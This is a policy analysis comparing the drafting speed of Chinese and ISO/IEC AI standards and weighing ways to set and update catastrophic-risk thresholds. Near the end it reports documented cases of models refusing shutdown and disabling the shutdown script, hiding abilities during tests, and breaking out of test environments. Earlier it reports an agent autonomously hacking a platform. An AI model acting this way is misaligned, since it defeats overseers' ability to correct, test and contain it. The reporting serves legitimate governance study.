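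Simcoe tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The data cover 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, when business was moving onto the internet. Proposed standards took an average of 774 days, compared with 595 days for documents that went through the same publication process but received no endorsement, which gave companies less reason to fight over them.

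The main result is that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in a working group added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months. Drafts from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

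The evidence is fairly good for an observational study. The unendorsed documents help separate delays caused by commercial conflict from ordinary ones, such as those caused by a slow chair or a difficult technology. But authors could move a contested draft from one track to the other, and Simcoe had to correct for this statistically. The IETF also differs from SC 42 because people take part as individuals and nobody votes on behalf of a country.

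If the result carries over, SC 42 should expect long delays on any limit that affects the largest AI developers, because they have a lot of money at stake and the committee needs their expertise. It would help to start before companies have built products that a limit might block. Simcoe's reason for tolerating delay is weaker here because AI systems become more capable while the committee waits, even if waiting may produce a better test for dangerous capabilities.

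All three models deal with standards that firms want to follow once they exist, because a product is worth more when it works with everyone else's. With a catastrophic-risk limit, however, a developer may gain most by secretly breaking the limit while its rivals obey it. SC 42 could agree on what the limit is and how to test for it, but governments or customers would still have to make companies comply. The economic case for committees is therefore weaker for catastrophic-risk limits than for compatibility standards.

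### Whether the vote rewards obstruction

The ISO/IEC process answers every objection, but its rules give some protection against favouring whoever objects most. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they can record it and carry on. SC 42 has already done something similar, when it asked for a second ballot on lightweight AI systems over an American objection.

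The voting rules also make it harder to oppose a draft without good reason. A country that votes against one has to state technical reasons, which other countries can see. A government that only wants to protect its companies must therefore find an argument that experts will take seriously. Sometimes that argument will be right, and the objection will improve the standard.

Members can delay a draft more easily than they can defeat it. If the secretariat wants to move a committee draft forward, any two full members have eight weeks to force a meeting about it. If the meeting ends without agreement, the secretariat has 12 weeks to circulate a new draft. Consultation then takes another eight weeks, and compiling the comments takes up to four. One round can take 32 weeks, plus the wait for the meeting.

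The 2026 deadlines may make this tactic more attractive. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a personal commentary by a long-time member of SC 27, the sister committee on security, warns that national bodies could deliberately draw a project into side issues until its time runs out. The commentary calls this opinion "somewhat cynical" and names no case where a national body has done so. But Farrell and Simcoe's theory supports the worry. In their theory, a useful deadline forces a choice between the proposals, so nobody can prevent a standard by waiting. The ISO/IEC deadline instead cancels the project, which is what an opponent of any limit would want.

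If a project faces cancellation, the committee can ask for the extra 12 months, and the board that oversees technical work can order it to submit the latest draft for publication as a Technical Specification. Supporters could also start again with most of the text already written. But a determined group of countries could still delay the project by a year or two, which may be a long time for a limit on systems that change every few months.

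Outvoting members that obstruct a standard works best when they are not the ones who need to follow it. If only the United States and China opposed a limit, the other members could pass it easily, but most of the companies it was written for would answer to governments that had rejected it.

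## The argument for keeping risk thresholds outside formal standards

A third view is that the description of a danger and the threshold at which a developer must stop belong in separate documents, whereas both arguments so far assume that one document should contain both. A committee such as SC 42 would agree on vocabulary and testing methods, which stay useful for years, and a smaller body that can act within weeks would publish the threshold. Drink-driving rules already work this way. Technical standards cover how a breathalyser must perform, while each country sets its own alcohol limit and can change it without changing the standard.

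A panel on frontier AI came close to this position at a summit in Denver in July 2026. ANSI (2026) reports that the panel discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling could stand in for data on past harm, which doesn't exist yet, and how to write standards abstract enough to last. Speakers that day included people from the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. ANSI doesn't attribute the ideas to any of them, and "abstract enough to last" could mean leaving the numbers out or just choosing them carefully. The EU has gone further by giving its executive the power to change a number in its AI law. The case for the third view therefore rests more on how existing rules work than on anyone's statement of it.

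### Outcome, threshold and test

A limit on dangerous AI has three parts: the harm it is meant to prevent (the outcome), the level of capability at which that harm becomes too likely (the threshold), and the procedure that measures that capability (the test). These parts go out of date at different speeds, so a document that contains all three needs revising as often as the shortest-lived one.

For the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks, the intended outcome might be that nobody uses a released model to shut down a region's hospitals. That wording could stay the same for decades.

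A hypothetical threshold might forbid releasing a model if people with ordinary computer skills who use it break into a well-defended network in more than one attempt in ten. This threshold would need revising every year or two. It could rise if hospitals improved their defences, because the same level of skill would do less damage, but it would have to fall if attackers found a way to repeat one break-in across thousands of networks.

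The test might give 50 volunteers five days to attack a practice network with planted flaws. It could be useless within months. Someone might publish the solutions, which would end up in the next model's training data. A developer might also connect an existing model to better hacking tools, which would raise its success rate without new training.

A threshold can fail even when its number is current. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The invented threshold measures how much a model helps a human attacker, so it would have missed an agent that attacked on its own. The wording of the outcome also needs a small change, since it mentions only people who use a model. A body that could change only the number couldn't have fixed either problem. It would have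 needed authority to change what the threshold measures.

The threshold and the test are also harder to separate than the scheme suggests, because a threshold is usually a score on a particular test. Suppose a developer may not release a model that scores above 50 out of 100, and the testers replace some leaked tasks with harder ones. A model that scored 60 on the old version now scores 40, so the developer may release it, although it is as dangerous as before. To prevent this, the testers would have to run the same models on both versions and lower the limit to match, to about 33 if all scores fall in proportion. Whoever maintains the test therefore has some control over the threshold, even without formal power to set it.

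SC 42 already leaves some tests to others. Two of its AI testing standards, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as examples of standardised testing. SC 42 is also drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmark quality, safety evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. MLCommons can update a benchmark without a vote by 40 countries. But citing a benchmark as an example neither obliges anyone to use it nor sets a score at which a release must stop.

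### How the EU has divided the work

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can change this number without a standards committee vote, using a delegated act, which adjusts details of an existing law. The European Parliament and the member governments have three months to block the change, or six if they extend the period.

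A provider may release a model that exceeds the compute threshold, but it must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the model's risks. The threshold is therefore not a catastrophic-risk limit. Still, it is a useful test of the third view, because one body can change it without redrafting the rest of the law.

So far, that power hasn't produced a quick change. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments that September on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher number, to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption. A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, called for 10²⁶, ten times the current figure. By February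 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi expected dozens of models to pass it within months.

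The delay may be due to the difficulty of choosing a number. The procedure is probably not the cause, because the Commission can start it alone. People who agree that the threshold is outdated can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would free a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations from the presumption, which makes sense if such models have become ordinary. But developers also keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

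The Act offers two ways to correct the compute threshold when it misclassifies a model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A provider above the threshold can contest its classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. These decisions are based on what a model can do, so they may keep the rules more current than a new compute figure would, but they take more work because someone has to examine each model.

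The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it in under a year, between 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to a Commission consultation paper published by Open Future (2025). It missed its target date of 2 May 2025 by about two months. The total drafting time was still close to the eight or nine months TC260 spent on TC260-003, which suggests that a democratic government can also get a detailed text written quickly when a law sets a deadline.

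The Code still leaves risk thresholds largely to the companies. Each provider writes its own Safety and Security Framework, which states the level of risk it will accept. The framework must also name who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains these roles in detail. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Code therefore mostly sets management requirements. A company could tighten or loosen its limit on cyberattack capabilities overnight, and the public would depend on the Commission to object if it loosened the limit.

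By late 2026 the Commission had the means to do so. Most relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission, and a provider that doesn't sign must comply some other way. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents.

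Staffing may now limit the EU more than the law does. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when the new powers began. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and pointed to the dangerous cyberattack capabilities that the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired that year. A regulator that can't repeat a company's cyberattack test has little basis for setting the threshold, even if the law lets it act quickly.

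### Faster routes within ISO and IEC

A standards committee doesn't have to hand its thresholds to a government. ISO and IEC have several procedures that are quicker than the normal ballots. An ordinary amendment isn't quicker, because it goes through the same drafting and voting stages as a revision, and a third amendment forces a new edition. ISO/IEC allows corrections only for mistakes, not for outdated information. Users with an urgent question can get a clarification within four weeks of the responsible group accepting the question, but a clarification can't change what the standard requires.

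Five other tools look more promising.

| Tool | Time needed | Who decides | How a threshold could change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | One eight-week ballot, plus any drafting | A simple majority of the full members that vote | A new ballot |
| International workshop agreement | At least 90 days' notice, then one or more meetings | The participants, with the chair judging consensus | A new workshop, or conversion into another type of document |
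| Adoption of an outside text | A four-week ballot, then a 12-week ballot | Two thirds of voting full members each time; in the second ballot, also no more than a quarter of all votes against | The whole process again, if the outside body proposes the revision |
| Maintenance agency | No fixed time | Members appointed by the ISO and IEC technical management boards | By whatever procedure the boards approve |
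| Standard kept as a database | About 28 weeks per change at the default lengths | National bodies, under the usual voting thresholds | Another change request |

A PAS is probably the best choice for a first threshold. ISO/IEC reserves it for urgent market needs, and if an outside organisation has already published a suitable text, SC 42's chair could start the ballot without a committee vote. For example, if several national AI safety institutes published a joint threshold for cyberattack capabilities in January, SC 42 could finish voting on it in March. However, the threshold could pass with almost half of the voting countries against it, and ISO/IEC permits competing specifications on the same subject. Any PAS also expires after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

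Workshop agreements require no national votes. Any organisation can register, so AI developers and safety institutes could negotiate directly. The agreement is published without further approval unless someone appeals within eight weeks. Organisers must seek a balance of interests, but the only firm condition is that participants come from more than one country, so companies from two countries could meet it without anyone from China taking part.

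Adopting an outside text as a full International Standard takes 16 weeks of voting. An organisation that wants to submit its own texts regularly first needs recognition from the committee, which requires another eight-week ballot. Countries can't rewrite the text during the adoption process. If their comments show that it needs immediate changes, the adoption ends or the project moves to the normal procedure. The process therefore suits a finished and widely used specification better than a disputed limit.

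JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, has long experience of this route. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 18 approved submitters, including the World Wide Web Consortium, which has had several web specifications approved as ISO/IEC standards. JTC 1 calls this its "PAS process", although the result is a full standard. According to the plan, many new standards start in consortia because people think working there is easier and faster. ISO and IEC can benefit from that speed by adopting a consortium's specification later, but only if the consortium has already resolved the disagreements over what it should say.

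Of the five, a maintenance agency comes closest to the third view. ISO/IEC intends it for documents that need frequent modification. SC 42 could vote once on the outcome, the testing method and the agency's powers, and the agency could then update the threshold. The committee would need to plan early, because the management boards should decide on the agency before the standard is published. The boards must also approve the agency's procedures and authorise any power to update the document. The agency's speed would depend on how much power the boards were willing to give it, and authority over a number that can block a commercial product's release is a lot to delegate.

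A database is slower but keeps the countries in charge. Each threshold could be one entry. A change request would normally get four weeks of preparation, eight of comments, four of revision and six of voting, with up to four more weeks to report the result and two to publish it. Publication would therefore follow the last revision by at most 12 weeks, half of the 24 that can pass in the normal procedure. But SC 42 would first have to create the database, which means a proposal, a committee stage, two ballots and approval by the management boards, so the time savings would start only with the second version of a threshold.

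It is unclear whether SC 42 has used any of these tools. The adoption cases in JTC 1's plan come from elsewhere in the organisation, such as a specification for radio-frequency tags that the standards group GS1 submitted in 2004. SC 42 chose the slow route of an ordinary amendment for its generative AI vocabulary, even though ISO/IEC lists terms and definitions among the items suitable for databases. Vocabulary is also much less controversial than a limit on releasing models, so the committee may not be eager to try a faster route for catastrophic risk.

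### Who would control the number

The most serious objection is that the body that updates the thresholds would hold the real power. Companies will fight over the score that stops a release much more than over a standard that explains how to run a cyberattack test. If that score is in a separate list, lobbyists only need to persuade the people who maintain the list, and they can try again every few months.

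The EU's experience gives some support to this worry. France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold partly to help their own companies. They may still have been right, since the old threshold may well have covered too many harmless models. But their push shows that a body with the power to update a threshold can also relax it. One safeguard would be to let the quick body tighten a limit alone but require a full vote to loosen it. A false alarm could then keep a harmless model off the market for a year or more while countries voted.

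In SC 42 the same objection would soon become a dispute between governments. ISO/IEC recommends that, wherever possible, the secretariat of the committee that wrote a standard also run its maintenance agency, which for SC 42 would mean ANSI. China would have good reason to resist letting an American organisation run the agency that updates limits on Chinese models, even if the agency's members came from many countries. The United States would presumably object just as strongly if CESI ran it. A long dispute over who should host the agency could take as much time as the agency was supposed to save.

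A threshold outside the standard would also lose some of the standard's legitimacy, because a number that one regulator publishes on its own website doesn't get the special standing that international standards have under WTO rules. ISO/IEC's drafting principles are another reason to keep the threshold in the standard. They favour performance requirements over design requirements, and a capability threshold is a performance requirement. Removing it could leave a standard that covers how to measure a danger but not when developers should act on the result.

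Supporters can reply that the alternative may be no threshold. Countries that would never agree on a threshold might still agree on a test, and comparable results would make it easier to see when one government is being reckless. ISO/IEC lets a standard include a few clearly defined options where national laws or market needs differ, so SC 42 could include more than one threshold in a standard.

This reply is convincing for dangers that stay within one country's borders. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because a model released under a lax threshold in one country can help someone attack hospitals in another. The model's developer could truthfully claim to have followed the international standard.

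## How much faster Chinese drafting is, document by document

TC260 wrote TC260-003 in eight or nine months, while SC 42 took almost 40 months to write ISO/IEC 42001. On these figures China is four to five times as fast, but TC260-003, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, is not a full standard. China's national standard on the same subject as TC260-003 took about 22 months, and SC 42 also writes documents that are lighter than a full standard.

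### Start and end dates

Drafting time normally runs from a project's formal approval to its publication. TC260-003 had no formal approval, so its time runs from the month drafting began. For several SC 42 projects, the start date is the publication date minus the project's total length in months, both taken from the committee's resolutions.

| Document | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 | Drafting began, June 2023 | TC260 released it, 29 February 2024 | 8 to 9 months |
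| GB/T 45654-2025 | Drafting began, June 2023 | SAC issued it, 25 April 2025 | About 22 months |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Drafting began, June 2023 | It took effect, 1 November 2025 | About 29 months |
| TC260 guide on generative AI incidents | Consultation opened, mid-December 2024 | TC260 adopted it, 15 September 2025 | About 9 months, plus the drafting before consultation |
| Mandatory standard on AI agents | SAC's project notice, 27 June 2026 | Draft due for approval, late December 2027 | 18 months (planned) |
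| ISO/IEC 42001 | Project began, 26 August 2020 | Publication, 18 December 2023 | Almost 40 months |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | 26 October 2023 (calculated) | Publication due, 26 October 2026 | 36 months (planned) |
| ISO/IEC 23053, Amendment 1 | 26 October 2023 (calculated) | Publication due, 26 October 2026 | 36 months (planned) |
| ISO/IEC TR 42109, on human-machine teaming | SC 42 registered it, 26 April 2024 | Unpublished in June 2026 | Almost 26 months so far |
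| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, on verifying and validating AI systems | July to October 2022 (calculated) | Unpublished in June 2026 | At least 44 months so far |

Only one row has a full set of dates for a finished International Standard. Work on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, began on 26 August 2020. It reached the draft stage on 9 November 2022 and was published on 18 December 2023. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for the standard, titled *Information technology* (2023), gives a due date of 26 August 2023, so the project overran its 36-month plan by almost four months.

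The table omits four other well-known SC 42 standards because a drafting time can't be calculated from a publication date alone. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, 2022), came out on 19 July 2022. ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on managing AI risk, followed in February 2023, according to ISO (2023). ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, is a 2025 edition, and ISO listed ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that audit AI management systems, as published by June 2026. The comparison between national and International Standards therefore depends heavily on ISO/IEC 42001, which may have been drafted more slowly or quickly than usual.

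Three Chinese standards are missing for the same reason. Two of them, GB/T 45674 on data annotation and GB/T 45652 on pre-training and fine-tuning data, accompany GB/T 45654. Both were still in progress in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs, and both had national-standard numbers by the time GB/T 45654 came out. That suggests they took closer to the 22 months of GB/T 45654 than the eight or nine of TC260-003, but it doesn't give an exact time for either.

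The third is GB 45438-2025, the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. Its number indicates that it was approved in 2025. TC260 had released a draft guide on the same subject in August 2023, at least 16 months earlier, but work on the standard may not have started until some time after that.

### Three ways to compare

| Comparison | Chinese document | SC 42 document | Difference |
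|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest against slowest finished document | TC260-003, 8 to 9 months | ISO/IEC 42001, almost 40 months | About 31 months |
| National standard against International Standard | GB/T 45654, about 22 months | ISO/IEC 42001, almost 40 months | About 18 months |
| Light document against light document | TC260-003, 8 to 9 months | TR 42109, almost 26 months so far | At least 17 months |

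Comparing full standards instead of the fastest and slowest documents cuts the 31-month gap by about 13 months. China is still much faster, but SC 42 takes less than twice as long, rather than four or five times.

The 22 months include some work from before the project had official status. The drafters didn't present it to expert reviewers until August or September 2023, according to Geopolitechs. If we count only from formal approval, as SC 42 does, GB/T 45654 took at most 20 months and SC 42 took about twice as long.

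The generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 provides a second check, because it dates from the same period as GB/T 45654. Its plan allowed 36 months, 14 more than GB/T 45654 took, although the amendment was a smaller job.

For light documents, the size of China's advantage depends on whether SC 42's planned or actual drafting time is used. SC 42 expected its report on human-machine teaming to take 12 months, only three or four more than TC260-003 took. By June 2026 the report had been in development for almost 26 months and was still unpublished, so the actual difference was at least 17 months and growing.

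These two documents aren't a perfect match either. The teaming report should have been easier to write, which makes the comparison worse for SC 42, but it was also far less urgent than TC260-003. TC260's incident-response guide is probably a fairer match. It took nine months from consultation to adoption, plus drafting time, compared with four and a half months from consultation to release for TC260-003.

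SC 42 also trails TC260 when documents are matched by subject. Its guidance on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, was a committee draft open for comment in June 2026, more than two years after TC260-003 came out. SC 42's project on what to include in AI incident reports had only just entered the work programme, nine months after TC260 adopted its incident guide. These gaps are differences in publication dates, though, so part of each may come from SC 42 starting later.

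### Where the months go

Splitting each full standard at the point where a draft went out for wide comment shows that most of China's advantage arises early.

| Document | From start to draft | From draft to publication |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654 | About 11 months | 11 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 26 months | 13 months |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | 22 months | 14 months (planned) |

The Chinese standard took about 15 months less than ISO/IEC 42001 to reach a draft, but only about two months less after that. Public consultation, technical review and SAC's approval took nearly as long in China as voting, comments and publication took in ISO and IEC.

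The split is approximate, because experts outside the working group probably saw a committee draft of ISO/IEC 42001 before November 2022. Moving the dividing line earlier would shift some months from the first column to the second and make SC 42's later stages look slower. However, the split for ISO/IEC 42001 is close to the one in ISO's older 36-month planning chart.

A first draft within a year would therefore help SC 42 more than a faster ballot. GB/T 45654 had a first draft that quickly, though its drafters could borrow from TC260-003.

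### The two generative AI amendments

In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 put a second generative AI amendment on the same 36-month timetable as the vocabulary amendment. The new amendment changes ISO/IEC 23053, which describes how the parts of an AI system that uses machine learning fit together.

The vocabulary amendment ran ahead of schedule at first. SC 42 had planned to begin consultation on a committee draft on 26 October 2025, but by then the project had already reached the next stage, the main vote. BSI published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the British copy of the draft being voted on, on 25 August. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) closed twelve weeks later, on 18 November.

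Progress then slowed, and in June 2026, seven months after the vote, ISO still listed both amendments at the close-of-voting stage. If the drafts needed technical changes, the finished texts had to be ready by about the start of August to meet the October deadline, because a final vote and publication together take about three months. It is unclear whether ISO and IEC managed this.

The European timetable gives a reason for doubt. European standards bodies are adopting both amendments, and the entries for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) and ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) list a publication date of 17 March 2027. The European versions could come out after the international ones, but if ISO and IEC also publish in March 2027, the amendments will have taken almost 41 months, slightly longer than ISO/IEC 42001 itself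 took.

SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* on 26 October 2025, while countries were still voting on Amendment 1 to the same vocabulary standard. A committee that runs projects in parallel can publish more often than its drafting times suggest. If each amendment takes three years and a new one starts every two, users get an update every two years, but work on each update began three years before it was published.

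### A one-year report in its third year

The report on human-machine teaming should have been one of SC 42's quickest projects, because it collects examples of people and AI systems solving problems together and sets no requirements that anyone could object to. SC 42 registered it at the April 2024 plenary without the ballot that a proposed standard needs. It planned to start consultation on a draft in August 2024 and publish the report on 26 April 2025.

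Six months later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee set a new publication date of 30 April 2026. That doubled the planned time from one year to two. The project missed that date too. By June 2026, consultation on the committee draft had closed, but the report hadn't reached its final draft.

A shortage of expert time is a more likely cause of this kind of delay than conflicts between countries or long voting periods, both of which are unlikely. By June 2026 SC 42 also listed teaming projects on a general framework and on organisational requirements, which may have drawn on the same volunteers. If so, considerably shorter ballots would not get this report out much sooner.

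### How SC 42's deadlines moved

Other projects besides the teaming report also got more time. At its April and October 2024 plenaries, SC 42 moved seven projects to a 36-month timetable, then the longest available. It also supported nine-month extensions for two projects, one of which was among those seven. Including the teaming report, that is nine projects, about a fifth of the 44 that SC 42 had under way that year.

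The United Kingdom objected to giving more time to two projects, a taxonomy of AI methods and a model for judging the quality of AI systems. Japan objected to the 36-month timetable for a report on AI in health informatics. SC 42 went ahead with all three changes.

| Project | Publication date set in April 2024 | Publication date set in October 2024 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-machine teaming (report) | 26 April 2025 | 30 April 2026 | Committee draft |
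| Visualising data quality (ISO/IEC 5259-6) | 29 August 2025 | No change | Published |
| Evaluating language-processing systems (ISO/IEC 23282) | 5 October 2025 | No change | Committee draft |
| Functional safety (ISO/IEC TS 22440, three parts) | 1 April 2026 | No change | Committee draft |
| AI in health informatics (report) | None set | 26 April 2026 | Final draft |
| Verification and validation (ISO/IEC TS 42119-3) | 30 July 2025 | 10 July 2026 | Final draft, second version |

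Five of these six projects were due to be published before June 2026, but only the data quality document was out by then. SC 42 may have changed some of the dates again after October 2024, but a new deadline wouldn't mean the documents were published any earlier.

This sample probably makes SC 42 look worse than it is. Projects that run smoothly rarely need a resolution about their deadlines, so they don't appear in the table. SC 42 published many other documents over the same period, and even the vocabulary amendment reached its main vote early. A better test would follow every project SC 42 started in a given year to publication or cancellation.

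A draft can need more time even when experts agree on its content. A specification on explaining AI decisions got nine extra months, according to a status report from around the end of 2024 by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. Discussion of the comments had ended in strong consensus, but the draft still needed editorial corrections before its final ballot. Another specification, on treating unwanted bias, needed two ballots on its final draft before publication.

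The project on verification and validation has the longest known time in the comparison. SC 42 started it under the number 17847 and later made it part of a series on testing AI. The April 2024 timetable implies that it started in July 2022, while the October extension implies October 2022. Counting from the later date, it had run for 44 months by June 2026 and was still unfinished. TC260-003 took at least 35 months less, but the gap between the fastest and slowest documents depends heavily on which documents are compared.

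China's planned dates warrant the same caution. In its notice on the agent standard, SAC tells the drafters to keep strictly to the timetable, but SC 42 also set firm dates for its teaming report. Even if the Chinese project stays on schedule, the standard probably won't be published until 2028. Until then, we can see only how much time China allows for an urgent subject, which may not match the time it needs.

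### Work before the official start

Both systems do some work before the official start, and leaving it out makes a project look faster than it was. In April 2024, SC 42 opened a preliminary item on the reliability of AI systems. In October it asked for a 12-week ballot on turning the item into a Technical Specification. The ballot couldn't have ended before about January 2025, so at least eight months passed before the official drafting time could begin. In June 2026, more than two years after SC 42 first took up the subject, the project was at the working-draft stage, which comes before the committee draft.

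A preliminary item on removing personal identities from training data had the same history. SC 42 opened it in April 2024 and asked for a ballot in October. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a registered project with no working draft yet.

The 18 months for China's agent standard also leave out the debate in TC260 over CAC's proposal, which came before the official start. The drafters may have done technical work before then too, which would make the deadline easier to meet than it looks.

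National copies of international standards can introduce a different error. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German version of the vocabulary amendment, has a start date of 24 May 2024, while SC 42's timetable implies October 2023. Using the German date for the international project would make SC 42 seem seven months faster.

### Cancelled and restarted projects

Averages based on published standards leave out projects that committees abandoned. If the slowest projects are the most likely to be abandoned, these averages will make a committee look faster than it is. The same applies to China, where a guide or draft standard that TC260 dropped would have no publication date.

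Restarting a project can hide some of the time spent on a standard. ISO/TC 154, a committee outside the AI field, cancelled its revision of ISO 7372 in September 2025 because the work was still at an early stage and a nine-month extension wouldn't be enough (*Cancellation and restart a revision of ISO 7372 with no scope expansion*, 2025). It restarted the project with a new publication date of 1 October 2028. Counting from the restart would give about 36 months and miss all the earlier work. Nothing suggests that SC 42 has done this with the documents in the main table, but a larger study would need to check.

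Counting cancellations isn't simple either, because some are a sign of progress. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2024), SC 42's sister committee on security, cancelled three preliminary items in one resolution. Two had too few experts to support them. The third was cancelled because the working group had agreed to go ahead with the revision it was exploring under that item.

### Issue dates and public texts

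TC260-003 is dated 29 February 2024, but Geopolitechs gives its release date as 4 March. The four-day difference does not affect a comparison measured in months.

The delay was longer for the national standard, GB/T 45654. The Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, but the text did not appear on TC260's website until 30 June. Measured to that date, the standard took about 24 months instead of 22. A company that relied on the website had four months, rather than six, to prepare before the standard took effect.

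The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is dated 28 May 2026, 13 months after SAC issued the standard. CSET had already translated the 2024 draft, so foreign companies could follow most of the content, but the final version added considerable detail. For the agent standard, however, SAC ordered an official English version along with the Chinese one in the June 2026 notice and assigned it to the same three organisations.

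ISO and IEC publish in English from the start, but readers usually have to pay. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) costs 225 Swiss francs. SC 42 wants the vocabulary amendment to be free. The price is trivial for a large AI developer, but a student, a journalist or a small safety organisation may find it easier to get a translated Chinese requirement than the international standard on the same subject.

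## Whether the faster documents set catastrophic-risk limits and keep them current

TC260 has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and all three versions discuss AI-assisted weapons and the loss of human control. The framework is therefore where China's speed is most likely to keep a catastrophic-risk limit current. So far, though, the updates have mainly kept the description of the danger current. The latest version covers events from only two months before its release, but its principles and risk descriptions don't specify a capability or behaviour at which a developer has to stop.

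### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI could find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets. It also said that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

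The remedies were limited. Developers should leave sensitive material about such weapons out of their training data, and providers should restrict their services and be able to trace what people use them for. A table at the end matches each risk to technical measures, but for loss of control it lists only emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Those controls don't cover experimental models in a developer's own laboratory, where a dangerous new capability would probably appear first.

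Version 1.0 came closest to setting a limit in a passage on registration. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", and requiring protection for them from design to maintenance, but it didn't give a number for the threshold. Even with a number, the threshold would, like the EU's compute threshold, have added safety duties without blocking a release.

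Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts deeper treatment of catastrophic risk among the new version's main changes. TC260 now warned that extremists could learn about weapons from AI systems that look up documents, as well as from what a model learned in training. The remedy the paper quotes, keeping weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0 and does little to stop a system from looking the information up.

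On loss of control, version 2.0 recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It didn't say what should trip a circuit breaker, so each company decides for itself what counts as extreme. A stated trigger could make the circuit breaker part of a real limit, such as a requirement that developers shut down any agent that tries to copy itself to an outside computer.

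The same version warned that AI's intelligence might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, says the update moved from a static list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. But TC260 updates the framework only about once a year. The three versions came out 371 and 364 days apart, and TC260 released both updates at China's annual cybersecurity week, so the timing seems to follow the conference calendar. If a sudden leap came in October, TC260 would not normally update the framework to cover it for another 11 months.

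TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some of the possibilities have now happened. It describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also adds a new kind of cyber risk, in which an agent with a legitimate task decides on its own to attack a computer system. The shutdown reports cast doubt on a remedy from version 2.0, because one-click control doesn't help much if the model can disable it.

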